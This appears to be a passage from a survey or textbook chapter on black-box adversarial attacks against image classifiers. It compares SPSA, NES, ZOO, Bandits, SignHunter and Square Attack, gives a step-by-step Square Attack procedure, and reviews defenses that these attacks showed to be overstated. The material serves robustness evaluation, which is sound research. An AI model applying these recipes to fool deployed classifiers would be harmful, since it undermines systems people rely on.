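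A rough estimate of the gradient can be enough because ℓ∞ attacks use only its signs. If the entries of the gradient and the noise are roughly normally distributed, a cosine of 0.20 means that about 56% of the signs are right, and a cosine of 0.85 means about 83%. The cosine is also the fraction of the possible increase in loss that a sign step achieves, so at 0.20 the step raises the loss by a fifth as much as a step with the exact signs would. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tested a similar case in *Prior Convictions*. They took 1,000 random ImageNet images, set a random 20% of the signs correctly and chose the others by coin toss, which also gives a fifth of the full increase. One step of size 0.05 fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images. That step was large, though. It raises the loss about as much as an exact-sign step of 0.01, which is more than the 2/255 (about 0.008) that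 Uesato and colleagues allowed on ImageNet.

Taking many steps makes up for much of the error in each gradient estimate. The noise is new at each step, while the gradient changes slowly. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry measured a cosine of about 0.9 between the true gradients at successive steps of an NES attack. Errors in the signs therefore tend to cancel over several steps, while the correct part accumulates. Adam helps in the same way, by averaging past estimates. With enough steps, an attack can succeed even when its estimates are nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Noisy estimates are a much greater handicap against a model that is actually robust, and SPSA did slightly worse than PGD on the adversarially trained network that Uesato and colleagues tested.

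### SPSA, NES and ZOO on the same network

Uesato and colleagues compared the three methods on an undefended ResNet-50 with 75% accuracy on ImageNet. They used 100 random test images, an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and at most 300 iterations, and varied the number of central differences per iteration. The first three columns show the accuracy that remained after the attack. They label these figures success rates in the table's caption, but a lower figure means a stronger attack. The last column gives the cosine from the formula above.

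| Differences per iteration | SPSA | NES | ZOO | Cosine for SPSA and NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% | 0.04 |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% | 0.06 |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% | 0.12 |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0.23 |

SPSA and NES are indistinguishable here, since a difference of one point is a single image. Both brought the accuracy down to 2%, although their estimates had a cosine similarity of only about 0.12 to the true gradient. For an undefended network at this budget, 300 steps along poor estimates worked as well as a few steps along accurate ones. With only 256 differences per iteration, the attack left the accuracy at 29%, which could be mistaken for robustness in a network that has none.

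ZOO did much worse, although its gradient estimates were no less accurate. Measured slopes for 256 random pixel values have about the same cosine with the gradient as an SPSA estimate from 256 directions. The difference comes from the ℓ∞ step. ZOO moves only the 0.17% of pixel values it has measured and gains about 0.17% of what an exact sign step would. SPSA moves every pixel value, most of them with signs barely better than random, and gains about 4%. With 8,192 differences, ZOO gains 5% and SPSA 23%. At 256 pixel values per iteration, ZOO could not have visited more than about half of the image in 300 iterations. Uesato and colleagues also left out the coarse perturbations and selective sampling that Chen and colleagues had added for ImageNet, which put ZOO at a disadvantage.

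The choice of method mattered less on CIFAR-10. All three methods reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 94.5% to zero with fewer than 32,768 queries per image, and SPSA brought it below 5% after 2,048. Uesato and colleagues concluded that the choice of gradient-free method is relatively unimportant. They recommended using many directions, because larger batches take longer to produce the first adversarial examples but find them more reliably.

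A gradient-free attack with 10,000 queries is a weak test of an ImageNet model, and an evaluator who owns the model has no reason to accept a query limit meant for outsiders. Cheng and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image against an Inception-v3 network behind JPEG compression, with perturbations bounded in the ℓ2 norm. SPSA fooled the network on 40.0% of images and NES on 47.3%. Uesato and colleagues set no such limit and reduced the accuracy of a network with JPEG compression to zero, though under a different threat model.

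### More efficient estimators

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proved that NES is close to the best possible estimator if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. Better attacks therefore need prior information about the gradient. Their attack used the gradient at the previous step and the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar gradients. With a limit of 10,000 queries, it failed on 4.6% of ImageNet images under an ℓ∞ budget, compared with 22.2% for NES.

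Cheng and colleagues biased the random directions towards the gradient of another network, called a surrogate. Against an undefended Inception-v3, this cut the average number of queries in successful attacks from 1,309 to 745. Their formula for weighting the surrogate shows how little information random directions give on large images. With 50 directions and about 268,000 pixel values, an attacker should use the surrogate's gradient alone once its cosine with the true gradient exceeds 0.02. Someone who evaluates a defense with full access can often use the same network, without the component that masks its gradient, as a good surrogate.

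Ma and Huang (2025), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization*, asked which random directions give an estimate with the smallest possible variance as the width shrinks to zero. Directions of constant length do, including ±1 vectors, points on a sphere and single pixels. Normally distributed directions vary in length, which increases the variance, but only by a term of size 2 beside one of size $d$. This is less than 0.1% for a CIFAR-10 image, which explains why SPSA and NES performed alike. Ma and Huang also found a second kind of optimal direction, whose length can vary but whose component along the gradient always has the same size. The attacker doesn't know the gradient, so the method uses an estimate of it. These directions are more accurate for the pixels where the gradient is large, so they should help most if a few pixels dominate. Ma and Huang ran their tests on synthetic functions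 and on fine-tuning a language model, so the value of these directions for attacks remains to be shown.

Qiu and colleagues borrowed two techniques from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. They showed that the one-sided NES estimate, which subtracts the loss at the current image from the loss at each random point, is identical to a standard learning rule called REINFORCE. The subtracted loss is a baseline that reduces noise without changing the estimate's average. They replaced it with the average loss over many recent queries, which is steadier, and reused queries from earlier steps in each new estimate. In their tests, which included an adversarial attack, the method consistently converged faster than other gradient-free methods and reached better final results.

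Less noise brings the estimate closer to the gradient of the smoothed loss, but the smoothing width still determines how smooth that loss is. If the width is too small, a more efficient estimator only arrives at a masked model's misleading gradient sooner. The same is true of methods that estimate curvature as well as slope. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) describes one such method, which also reuses earlier queries. On an MNIST network, it needed about a quarter as many iterations as the plain estimator to find an adversarial example.

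## Random search with no gradient estimate: Square Attack

SPSA, NES and Bandits-style refinements all turn differences between loss values into an estimate of the gradient, and all of them depend on a width that suits the model. Random search leaves the estimate out. The attacker makes a random change to the image, queries the model once, and keeps the change if the result is better. If it isn't, the attacker returns to the previous image and tries another change. With the margin $m$ as the loss, which the attacker wants to push below zero, one step is

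$$x^{t+1} = \begin{cases} x' & \text{if } m(x',y) < m(x^t,y),\\ x^t & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad x' = \Pi_{S(x)}(x^t+\delta^t),$$

where $\delta^t$ is the random change and Π again projects into the allowed set. Rastrigin introduced the method in 1963. Unlike sampling random points from the allowed set, it builds on its successes, because each new change starts from the best image so far.

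The formula does not specify how to sample $\delta^t$, and the attack's efficiency depends almost entirely on that choice. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) samples single-colour squares at random positions.

### The ℓ∞ attack step by step

The image is $w$ pixels wide and high, and each pixel has three colour values. The attack runs as follows.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each colour channel, choose a sign at random and add +ε or −ε to the whole column. Query the model.
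2. Look up the side length $h$ for the current query in a fixed schedule.
3. Choose a random position for an $h \times h$ square that lies entirely inside the image.
4. For each colour channel, draw +2ε or −2ε with equal probability and add it to all $h^2$ values of that channel inside the square.
5. Clip every value to within ε of the original image, and then to the range of valid pixels.
6. Query the model. Keep the new image if its margin is lower than the lowest so far, and discard it otherwise.
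7. Stop when the margin is negative or the queries run out. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The factor of 2 in step 4 keeps every pixel value at the edge of its allowed range. Take a value of 100 on the 255 scale and ε = 8. After the stripes it is either 108 or 92. If the square adds 16, the result is 124 or 108, and clipping turns both into 108. If it subtracts 16, both end at 92. The square therefore replaces the earlier perturbation with one sign per channel, which gives eight possible colours. Only values close to black or white cannot move by the full 8 in both directions. For example, a value of 3 can go up to 11 but only down to 0.

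Earlier attackers had noticed that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually change every pixel value by the full ε. If the margin were linear in the image, some perturbation of this kind would minimize it, because each value should move as far as allowed in the direction that lowers the margin. Real networks are not linear, but searching only among these perturbations still leaves just two options for each value, +ε or −ε. It also means that every query tests a full-strength perturbation, whereas most NES queries only test points near the current image.

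### How the square shrinks

The schedule has one free parameter, the fraction $p$ of the image that the first squares cover. The side length is the whole number closest to $\sqrt{p\,w^2}$. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attacker halves $p$ after queries 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. Each halving divides the side by about 1.41. For a 224-pixel ImageNet image and $p = 0.05$, the first side is $\sqrt{0.05 \cdot 224^2} = 50.1$, and the schedule is:

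| Queries | Fraction $p$ | Side in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5% | 50 |
| 11–50 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 51–200 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 201–1,000 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 4,001–6,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 6,001–8,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 8,001–10,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

Large squares make coarse progress at first, and small ones refine the pattern later, much as an optimizer reduces its step size. For budgets other than 10,000 queries, Andriushchenko and colleagues stretch or compress the schedule in proportion, so a run of 1,000 queries differs from the first 1,000 queries of a longer run. Users of Torchattacks, a public library of attack code, can switch this rescaling off. AutoAttack starts with $p = 0.8$ and stops after 5,000 queries but keeps the halving points for 10,000. On a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, its squares therefore shrink from 29 pixels to 4, whereas with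 the original default of $p = 0.3$ they shrink from 18 pixels to 1.

The exact values of $p$ and its halving schedule matter little on undefended networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues varied $p$ from 0.0125 to 0.4 on a ResNet-50, and the attack always succeeded, averaging fewer than 140 queries. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, lists a ninth halving, after query 500, in the original schedule. This extra halving would shrink the last squares to 2 pixels. The best alternative schedule that Wang tried lowered the average on ResNet-50 only from 78 queries to 74, and it did worse on Inception-v3. Adding several squares per query increased the number of queries needed, with the average on ResNet-50 rising to 194 for 16 squares at a time.

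### The ℓ2 version

An ℓ2 limit applies to the length of the whole perturbation, so once that length reaches ε, the attacker can enlarge the perturbation in one place only by shrinking it in another. The ℓ2 attack therefore picks two random windows, sets the perturbation to zero in one, and uses the squared length this frees to enlarge the perturbation in the other. For example, windows with squared lengths of 3 and 1 end up with 4 and 0, so the total stays the same. The attack also reuses any length lost when pixel values are clipped to the valid range.

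In the window that gains perturbation, the attacker adds a pattern with two peaks of opposite sign that fade towards the edges, because successful ℓ2 perturbations tend to concentrate in a few places. The attack starts from a 5 × 5 grid of these patterns. Against a ResNet-50 with ε = 5, it failed on 0.7% of images and needed 616 queries on average.

### Why squares suit image networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues justify the square shape by looking at the first layer of a convolutional network, which slides a small filter of $s \times s$ weights over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A perturbation changes that sum by at most ε times the total absolute value of the weights it covers. This bound is largest when the perturbation covers the whole filter, so an attacker who doesn't know the weights should choose the shape that fully covers the filter at as many positions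 as possible.

An $s \times s$ filter fits entirely inside an $a \times b$ rectangle at $(a-s+1)(b-s+1)$ positions. If the attacker may change 36 pixels and the filter is 3 × 3, it fits inside a 6 × 6 square at 16 positions, a 4 × 9 rectangle at 14, a 3 × 12 rectangle at 10 and a 2 × 18 strip at none. The Square Attack paper proves that among all shapes made of whole pixels, an exact or approximate square always gives the most positions.

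This argument gives only an upper limit, which a perturbation reaches only if its sign at each pixel matches the sign of the filter's weight there. A square of uniform colour cannot do this for an edge-detecting filter, whose weights sum to zero, and it changes that filter's output only along the square's border.

Using a single sign per channel makes sense because the gradient often has the same sign at neighbouring pixels. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found that averaging the gradients of ImageNet images over square tiles, even large ones, gave a result that pointed in a similar direction. Suppose the gradient is 1 everywhere in a 50 × 50 block and each pixel changes by one unit. If all the changes have the same sign, their contributions add up to 2,500. If each pixel has its own random sign, most of the contributions cancel, and the sum is typically about 40 in size.

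In an ablation study, experimenters replace one part of a method at a time to measure how much each part contributes. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. "Scattered" means the attack changed the same number of pixels at random places.

| Shape of the change | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
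|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | Independent | Random | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
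| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Over ten runs with different random seeds, the full method's average varied by only about 2 queries, so most of these gaps are not due to chance. Gathering the changed pixels into a square saves the most queries, reducing the average from 401 to 153. Giving them a uniform sign then halves the average, although it makes little difference when the pixels are scattered. This fits the gradient argument, since there is no reason for pixels in different parts of the image to need the same sign. The choice between squares and rectangles matters less than one might expect from the filter argument.

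Every variant in the table fooled the network on all images, so on an undefended model the design affects only how quickly the attack succeeds. The attack also never failed on three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters have gaps between their weights, and it needed 48 to 86 queries on average. Its success therefore does not depend on compact filters.

### The convergence theorem and its gap

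Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that random search converges under certain conditions. Let $g$ be a smooth function, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. Over short distances, such a function is nearly linear. If an update δ would raise it, −δ would lower it, and as long as the updates have no preferred direction, a good share of them help. The search discards the rest. Curvature can spoil this for large updates, so their size has to shrink as the number of steps $T$ grows. With updates of scale $\gamma/\sqrt T$, the theorem states

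$$\min_{t \le T}\, \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla g(x_t)\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{\gamma\tilde C\sqrt T}\Big(g(x_0)-\mathbb{E}\,g(x_{T+1})+\frac{\gamma^2CL}{2}\Big).$$

The constant $C$ limits the size of the updates. The constant $\tilde C$ guarantees that a typical update has some component along the gradient, whatever the gradient's direction. The right-hand side falls as $1/\sqrt T$, so halving the bound takes four times as many queries.

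The theorem doesn't cover the actual attack. It assumes a search with no limit ε on the perturbation and no range of valid pixel values. In the actual attack, clipping cancels the change wherever a pixel's perturbation already has the sign that the square would give it. The theorem also assumes a smooth loss, which excludes networks built with ReLU, a common activation function with a kink at zero.

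The squares also fail to satisfy the condition on $\tilde C$. If the gradient alternates between +1 and −1 like a checkerboard, a 2 × 2 square of one colour always covers two pixels of each sign, so its effect is exactly zero and no number of such squares would make progress. The condition holds if every pixel in the square gets its own random sign. That variant, included in the table, needs 153 queries on average, about twice as many as the full method.

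Even where it applies, the theorem guarantees only that the search finds a point where the gradient is close to zero. An image on a flat part of a masked model's loss surface already meets this condition. The reasons to trust Square Attack on masked models are therefore experimental and come from the defenses it has broken.

### SignHunter and Bandits

Bandits, which Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry introduced in *Prior Convictions*, is one of two methods that mark the transition from gradient estimation to random search. It still estimates the gradient, but it carries a running estimate $v$ from step to step. At each step it draws a random direction $u$, queries the model at two points displaced from the current image along $v + \delta u$ and $v - \delta u$, and shifts $v$ towards whichever direction gave the higher loss. It then moves the image along $v$. The estimate can be coarser than the image,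 with one value for each square tile. An attacker has to tune the probe widths, the learning rate and the tile size.

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) presents SignHunter, which looks only for the signs of the gradient. It starts with an arbitrary sign for every pixel value and flips all of them. If the loss goes down, it reverses the flip. It then does the same with the first half of the values, the second half, each quarter, and so on down to single values. One full pass over $n$ values takes about $2n$ queries. If the loss is close to linear, the result is at least as strong as the fast gradient sign method, which uses the exact gradient. For an Inception-v3 image, however, a full pass takes as many queries as estimating the complete gradient pixel by pixel, far more than the usual limit of 10,000.

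SignHunter was designed to estimate the sign of the gradient, but its probe width equals ε and it keeps or rejects each flip by comparing two losses, so in practice it searches the corners of the allowed set, as Square Attack does. The main difference is that SignHunter works through a fixed division of the image into horizontal bands, while Square Attack can place a square anywhere and return to the same area many times.

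Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the three attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack, with the failure rate in brackets.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
| SignHunter | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
| Square Attack | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |

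The failure rate for Bandits on Inception-v3 is lower than the published 4.6% because Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed an error in how its code prepared the images. The averages slightly understate Square Attack's lead, because its average includes difficult images on which the other attacks failed. Square Attack's median on VGG-16 was one query, so the vertical stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. Wang's separate run gave similar results on ResNet-50, with 78 queries for Square Attack, 854 for Bandits and 1,335 for NES.

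Using squares explains only part of this lead. Scattered changes with independent signs took 401 queries, compared with 727 for Bandits on the same network. Staying at the corners and keeping only the changes that helped was already more efficient on that network than estimating a gradient.

These figures also depend heavily on the perturbation budget. A limit of 0.05 is 12.75/255, which leaves visible marks. At 4/255, Square Attack needed 652 queries on average against the same ResNet-50, nine times as many as at 0.05, and failed on 5.4% of images against Inception-v3. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defending against such attacks, still calls Square Attack very powerful and says it needs a few dozen queries, but that is true only for weak models and large budgets.

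### Rankings instead of differences

Square Attack uses the model's outputs only to check whether the new margin is lower than the best one so far, so any transformation that preserves the order of the margins leaves the attack unchanged. If a model divided all its margins by a thousand or cubed them, the same random draws would produce the same sequence of images, apart from rounding. SPSA and NES instead use how much the output differs between points about δ apart. They work only if those differences are larger than the rounding error and the estimated slope leads towards adversarial examples.

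The rippled loss $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ from the discussion of smoothing shows the advantage of comparing losses over large steps. The ripples raise or lower the loss by at most 0.01, so they can't reverse the order of the losses at two points more than 0.02 apart. A square with ε = 0.05 moves each input value it changes by 0.1, which is far enough for the comparison to always be correct. NES with σ = 0.001 would mostly follow the ripples.

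The size of the square plays the role of the width. On a 224-pixel image, a 50-pixel square changes about half of the values it covers and moves the image by about 6 in Euclidean distance, while a 3-pixel square moves it by about 0.4. SPSA's queries move an image of this size by 3.9 at every step. Square Attack thus tests the loss at many scales in a single run, so an evaluator who doesn't know the scale of a model's ripples has less to guess.

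Square Attack still needs the model's outputs to vary with the input. If they are flat, as with a hard maximum, every candidate ties with the one before. Square Attack rejects ties, so it keeps trying single squares on top of the starting stripes. SignHunter accepts ties, so it would change the perturbation at random. Noise in the outputs can also cause either attack to rank candidates incorrectly.

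The loss affects the ranking too. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) explains that the margin steers the search towards the nearest class boundary, whereas with cross-entropy the search drifts. Cross-entropy rewards any loss of confidence in the correct class, so successive squares may favour different wrong classes. For attacks that aim for one particular wrong class, however, Andriushchenko and colleagues found the margin inefficient. They suspected that the target class's strongest competitor keeps changing, so that successive squares cancel each other out. They used cross-entropy on the target class instead and succeeded on all 1,000 test images, with an average of 4,584 queries on Inception-v3.

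### Later improvements

*Opportunistic Target Selection* makes such attacks commit to one wrong class early in the search. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) replaces the squares with superpixels, which are compact groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It flips the signs in one superpixel at a time and divides the image more finely after each round. On 19 ImageNet models, most of them adversarially trained, its success rate after 1,000 queries was 2.1 percentage points higher than that of the best of four older attacks. In the same tests, SignHunter did better than Square Attack on every model after 100 queries but worse on every model after 1,000.

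Some of that gain might also come from a better schedule for the squares. Oe and colleagues used Square Attack's original settings, which Andriushchenko and colleagues had chosen for undefended ImageNet networks. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, tested an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet with the original schedule and with AutoAttack's. After 500 queries, robust accuracy was 50.6% with the original schedule and 45.2% with AutoAttack's. After 5,000 queries, it was 40.3% and 39.0%.

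Yatsura and colleagues then used two very small neural networks to set the size and colour of each square, based on how many queries had passed and how often recent squares had succeeded. They trained these networks using the gradients of a single CIFAR-10 model, but the finished attack needs no gradients. It shrinks the squares more slowly while large ones keep succeeding, and it picks black and white more often than other colours. On 16 adversarially trained or otherwise robust CIFAR-10 models, measured robust accuracy after 500 queries was on average 4.3 points lower than with the better of the two fixed schedules. After 5,000 queries, which an evaluator with full access to the model can easily run, the average difference was only 0.4 points.

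## Defenses whose robustness gradient-free attacks showed to be overstated

SPSA and Square Attack became standard checks because a few defenses published between 2017 and 2020 looked robust but were not. How much credit the gradient-free attack deserves in each case depends on which attacks the developers had already run and whether a better gradient attack would have found the same adversarial examples.

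### JPEG compression and PixelDefend

In 2017, Guo and colleagues proposed transforming each image before classifying it, hoping to remove any adversarial perturbation. JPEG compression was one of their weaker options, but Uesato and colleagues tested it in 2018 because it shows clearly how common attacks can fail. JPEG divides an image into 8 × 8-pixel blocks, converts each block into 64 frequency coefficients and rounds every coefficient to a multiple of a fixed step. Because of the rounding, the defended model has no useful gradient.

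Guo and colleagues had measured robustness with transfer attacks, computing adversarial images for the undefended classifier and testing them on the defended one. Uesato and colleagues repeated this test on ImageNet with ε = 2/255. The undefended classifier's accuracy on the PGD images was 0%, and JPEG compression raised it to 15%. Uesato and colleagues then ran SPSA on the compression and classifier as a single function, and accuracy fell to 0%.

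SPSA works here for the same reason as on the staircase function. Each query moves every pixel value by about 2.5 brightness levels, which shifts a typical frequency coefficient by about as much. At this test's quality setting of 75, JPEG rounds brightness coefficients in steps of 5 to about 60 levels, so a single query pushes only some of them over a rounding boundary. But an ImageNet picture has tens of thousands of coefficients, and averaging over 8,192 pairs of queries gives a usable slope.

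A gradient attack could have done the same with the workaround that Athalye and colleagues published in the same year, which treats the compression as if it did nothing on the backward pass. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, later automated such choices with a tool that searches combinations of attacks, losses and changes to the network for the one that works best against a given defense. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with JPEG compression in front and a component at the end that distorts the output probabilities, the search left a robust accuracy of 0.11% at ε = 4/255.

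Yao and colleagues also added both components to another CIFAR-10 classifier, which had a robust accuracy of about 5.2% at 8/255 without them. With the components, its robust accuracy was 15.27% under AutoAttack, even though they had given AutoAttack the workaround for JPEG. It was only 5.24% under their search, mainly because the search removed the distorting component before computing gradients. The components had added almost no robustness, although they made the model harder to attack.

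PixelDefend, which Song and colleagues proposed in 2017, cleans each image before classification. It changes each pixel value by up to 16/255 to make the image as probable as possible under a PixelCNN, a generative model of the training images. An attacker who wants an exact gradient has to differentiate through this whole optimization, and the gradient vanishes in the process. The strongest attack Song and colleagues found was a transfer attack using the one-step fast gradient sign method. Uesato and colleagues reproduced that result, measuring 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. SPSA on the complete system reduced accuracy to 10%.

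The 10% figure is rough. Every query runs the entire cleaning procedure, so they tested only 100 images, and ten survivors are compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 18%. They also used their own version of PixelDefend, which optimizes the image by gradient descent, whereas the original adjusts one pixel at a time. Neither the small sample nor the different version could explain a drop of 65 percentage points. The compute needed for each query also limited the length of the attack, and a longer one might have found more adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues got past PixelDefend with gradients in the same year, again using their workaround.

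Only these two results came from SPSA. Uesato and colleagues used gradient attacks to break the two top entries in a 2017 competition on adversarial defenses. Their abstract says that gradient-free optimization reduced the accuracy of several defenses to near zero, so readers can easily credit SPSA with these results too. The winner, by Liao and colleagues, was a denoising network trained to remove perturbations before classification. It is differentiable throughout, so PGD could attack the denoiser and the classifier as one network. The runner-up, by Xie and colleagues, resizes and pads every image by random amounts. To attack it, Uesato and colleagues ran gradient descent on the average margin, drawing a new resizing at each step.

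| Defense | Test | Accuracy under transfer attack | Stronger attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
| Denoising network | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | PGD through the denoiser | 0% |
| Random resizing | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | Gradient descent over random resizings | 1% |

PGD also defeated a detector that used the PixelCNN to flag improbable images. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary images, the detector caught 99.7% of standard PGD examples, but it caught none when the attackers added the image's probability to the PGD objective.

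Because all four starting figures come from transfer attacks, the table doesn't show SPSA beating PGD on the same model. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. In 2018, SPSA offered a way to attack a complete system without first working out how to get a gradient through it.

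### MNIST networks under ℓ2 attack

The Square Attack paper, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, directly compared PGD with gradient-free attacks on one network with masked gradients. Mądry and colleagues had trained this MNIST network to withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.3, but the paper attacked it with ℓ2 perturbations. Each gradient-free attack had 10,000 queries per image. The table shows the network's robust accuracy under each attack.

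| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 starts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack, 1 run | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At ε = 2.5, PGD with 100 starts overstated robust accuracy by at least 33.6 points. Each tenfold increase in the number of starts had lowered PGD's estimate by 15 to 18 points, with no sign of levelling off, so PGD might have come closer to Square Attack's result with far more computation. Square Attack needed only a single run, and its result depends little on the random seed. Over ten runs with different seeds on 1,000 images at ε = 2, robust accuracy averaged 16.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

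The paper doesn't explain why PGD does so badly, but a likely reason is how a network learns to resist ℓ∞ perturbations on MNIST. Almost every pixel in these images is either black (0) or white (1). With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most, so a network can resist changes to the background by ignoring values below 0.3. When Mądry and colleagues inspected their network, they found that filters in the first layer had turned into thresholds of this kind.

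A unit that computes max(0, x − 0.3) on a pixel value x has zero output and zero gradient for every x up to 0.3. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.3 cannot raise a black pixel past this threshold, so the robustness to such perturbations is real. But an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 lets an attacker raise 25 black pixels to 0.5, since 25 × 0.5² = 2.5². PGD doesn't raise these pixels because their gradient is zero, and it uses its budget on pixels that still have a gradient. Square Attack needs no gradient, and its concentrated patches can cross the threshold in one step.

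SignHunter is also gradient-free, but it left robust accuracy at 94.9%, far higher than PGD did. Its ℓ2 version changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 lets each pixel change by 2.5/√784, or about 0.09. The network had learned to withstand changes more than three times as large, so SignHunter searched only among images on which the network was already strong. SimBA, another random-search method, changes one pixel at a time by 0.5 and cannot undo earlier changes, so it can change at most 25 pixels within the same budget. Bandits did slightly better than PGD with 100 starts, but only after Andriushchenko and colleagues had tuned three of its parameters.

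This network's ℓ∞ robustness has held up, but on other MNIST networks, gradient attacks moderately overstated ℓ∞ robustness too. In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on nine MNIST networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight of them, leaving robust accuracy 0.6 to 5.6 points lower than the best of the three gradient attacks did. The largest gap was on a network with a published robust accuracy of 94.61%, where the best gradient attack left 93.56% and Square Attack left 88.00%. Adding the gradient attacks to Square Attack lowered the result on these eight networks by less than 0.2 points. On the ninth network, whose developers had reported 64.25%, a single gradient attack left 0%.

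Gradient attacks can sometimes match these results with more effort. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, the best white-box attack known when the Square Attack paper appeared reduced accuracy to 88.13%, compared with 88.25% for Square Attack after 50 runs of 20,000 queries per image. On a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, 50 runs of Square Attack reduced the lowest known accuracy from 93.33% to 92.58%.

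### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

Kannan and colleagues reported in 2018 that clean logit pairing, which pairs the logits of unaltered images only, was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets. This would have saved a lot of computation, since adversarial training runs an attack on every batch of training images. But clean logit pairing and logit squeezing make the loss surface rippled, as the earlier comparison of PGD settings showed.

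Mosbach and colleagues made that comparison, also attacked the networks with SPSA, and released the networks publicly. Andriushchenko and colleagues later ran three more gradient-free attacks on the same networks. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. "Tuned" PGD takes more and larger steps than usual, and "many starts" means 10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | PGD, usual settings | PGD, tuned, one start | PGD, tuned, many starts | SPSA | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack, one run |
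|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 44.8% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 54.1% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| Clean logit pairing, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

A gradient attack exposed the masking first, and Square Attack later confirmed it with much less computation. On MNIST, 10,000 PGD runs of 200 steps take two million gradient computations for every image that survives. Square Attack used at most 20,000 queries, each requiring less computation than a gradient. An evaluator in 2018 using the usual PGD settings would have needed either a great deal of computation or a good reason to be suspicious, whereas a single run of Square Attack would have shown that something was wrong.

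SPSA's 44.8% is well below 62.4%, so it would also have raised doubts, but the evaluator would still have believed that clean logit pairing gave substantial robustness. SPSA used 8,192 samples per step for 200 steps on MNIST, or at least 1.6 million queries, over 80 times as many as Square Attack. Mosbach and colleagues list SPSA among the attacks obstructed by the many local peaks. The peaks on these networks seem to be too wide for SPSA to smooth out.

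Like Square Attack, SignHunter changes pixels by large amounts, but it did hardly better on the MNIST networks than PGD with the usual settings. This may be because SignHunter's fixed bands let it get stuck, while Square Attack avoids this by choosing positions at random.

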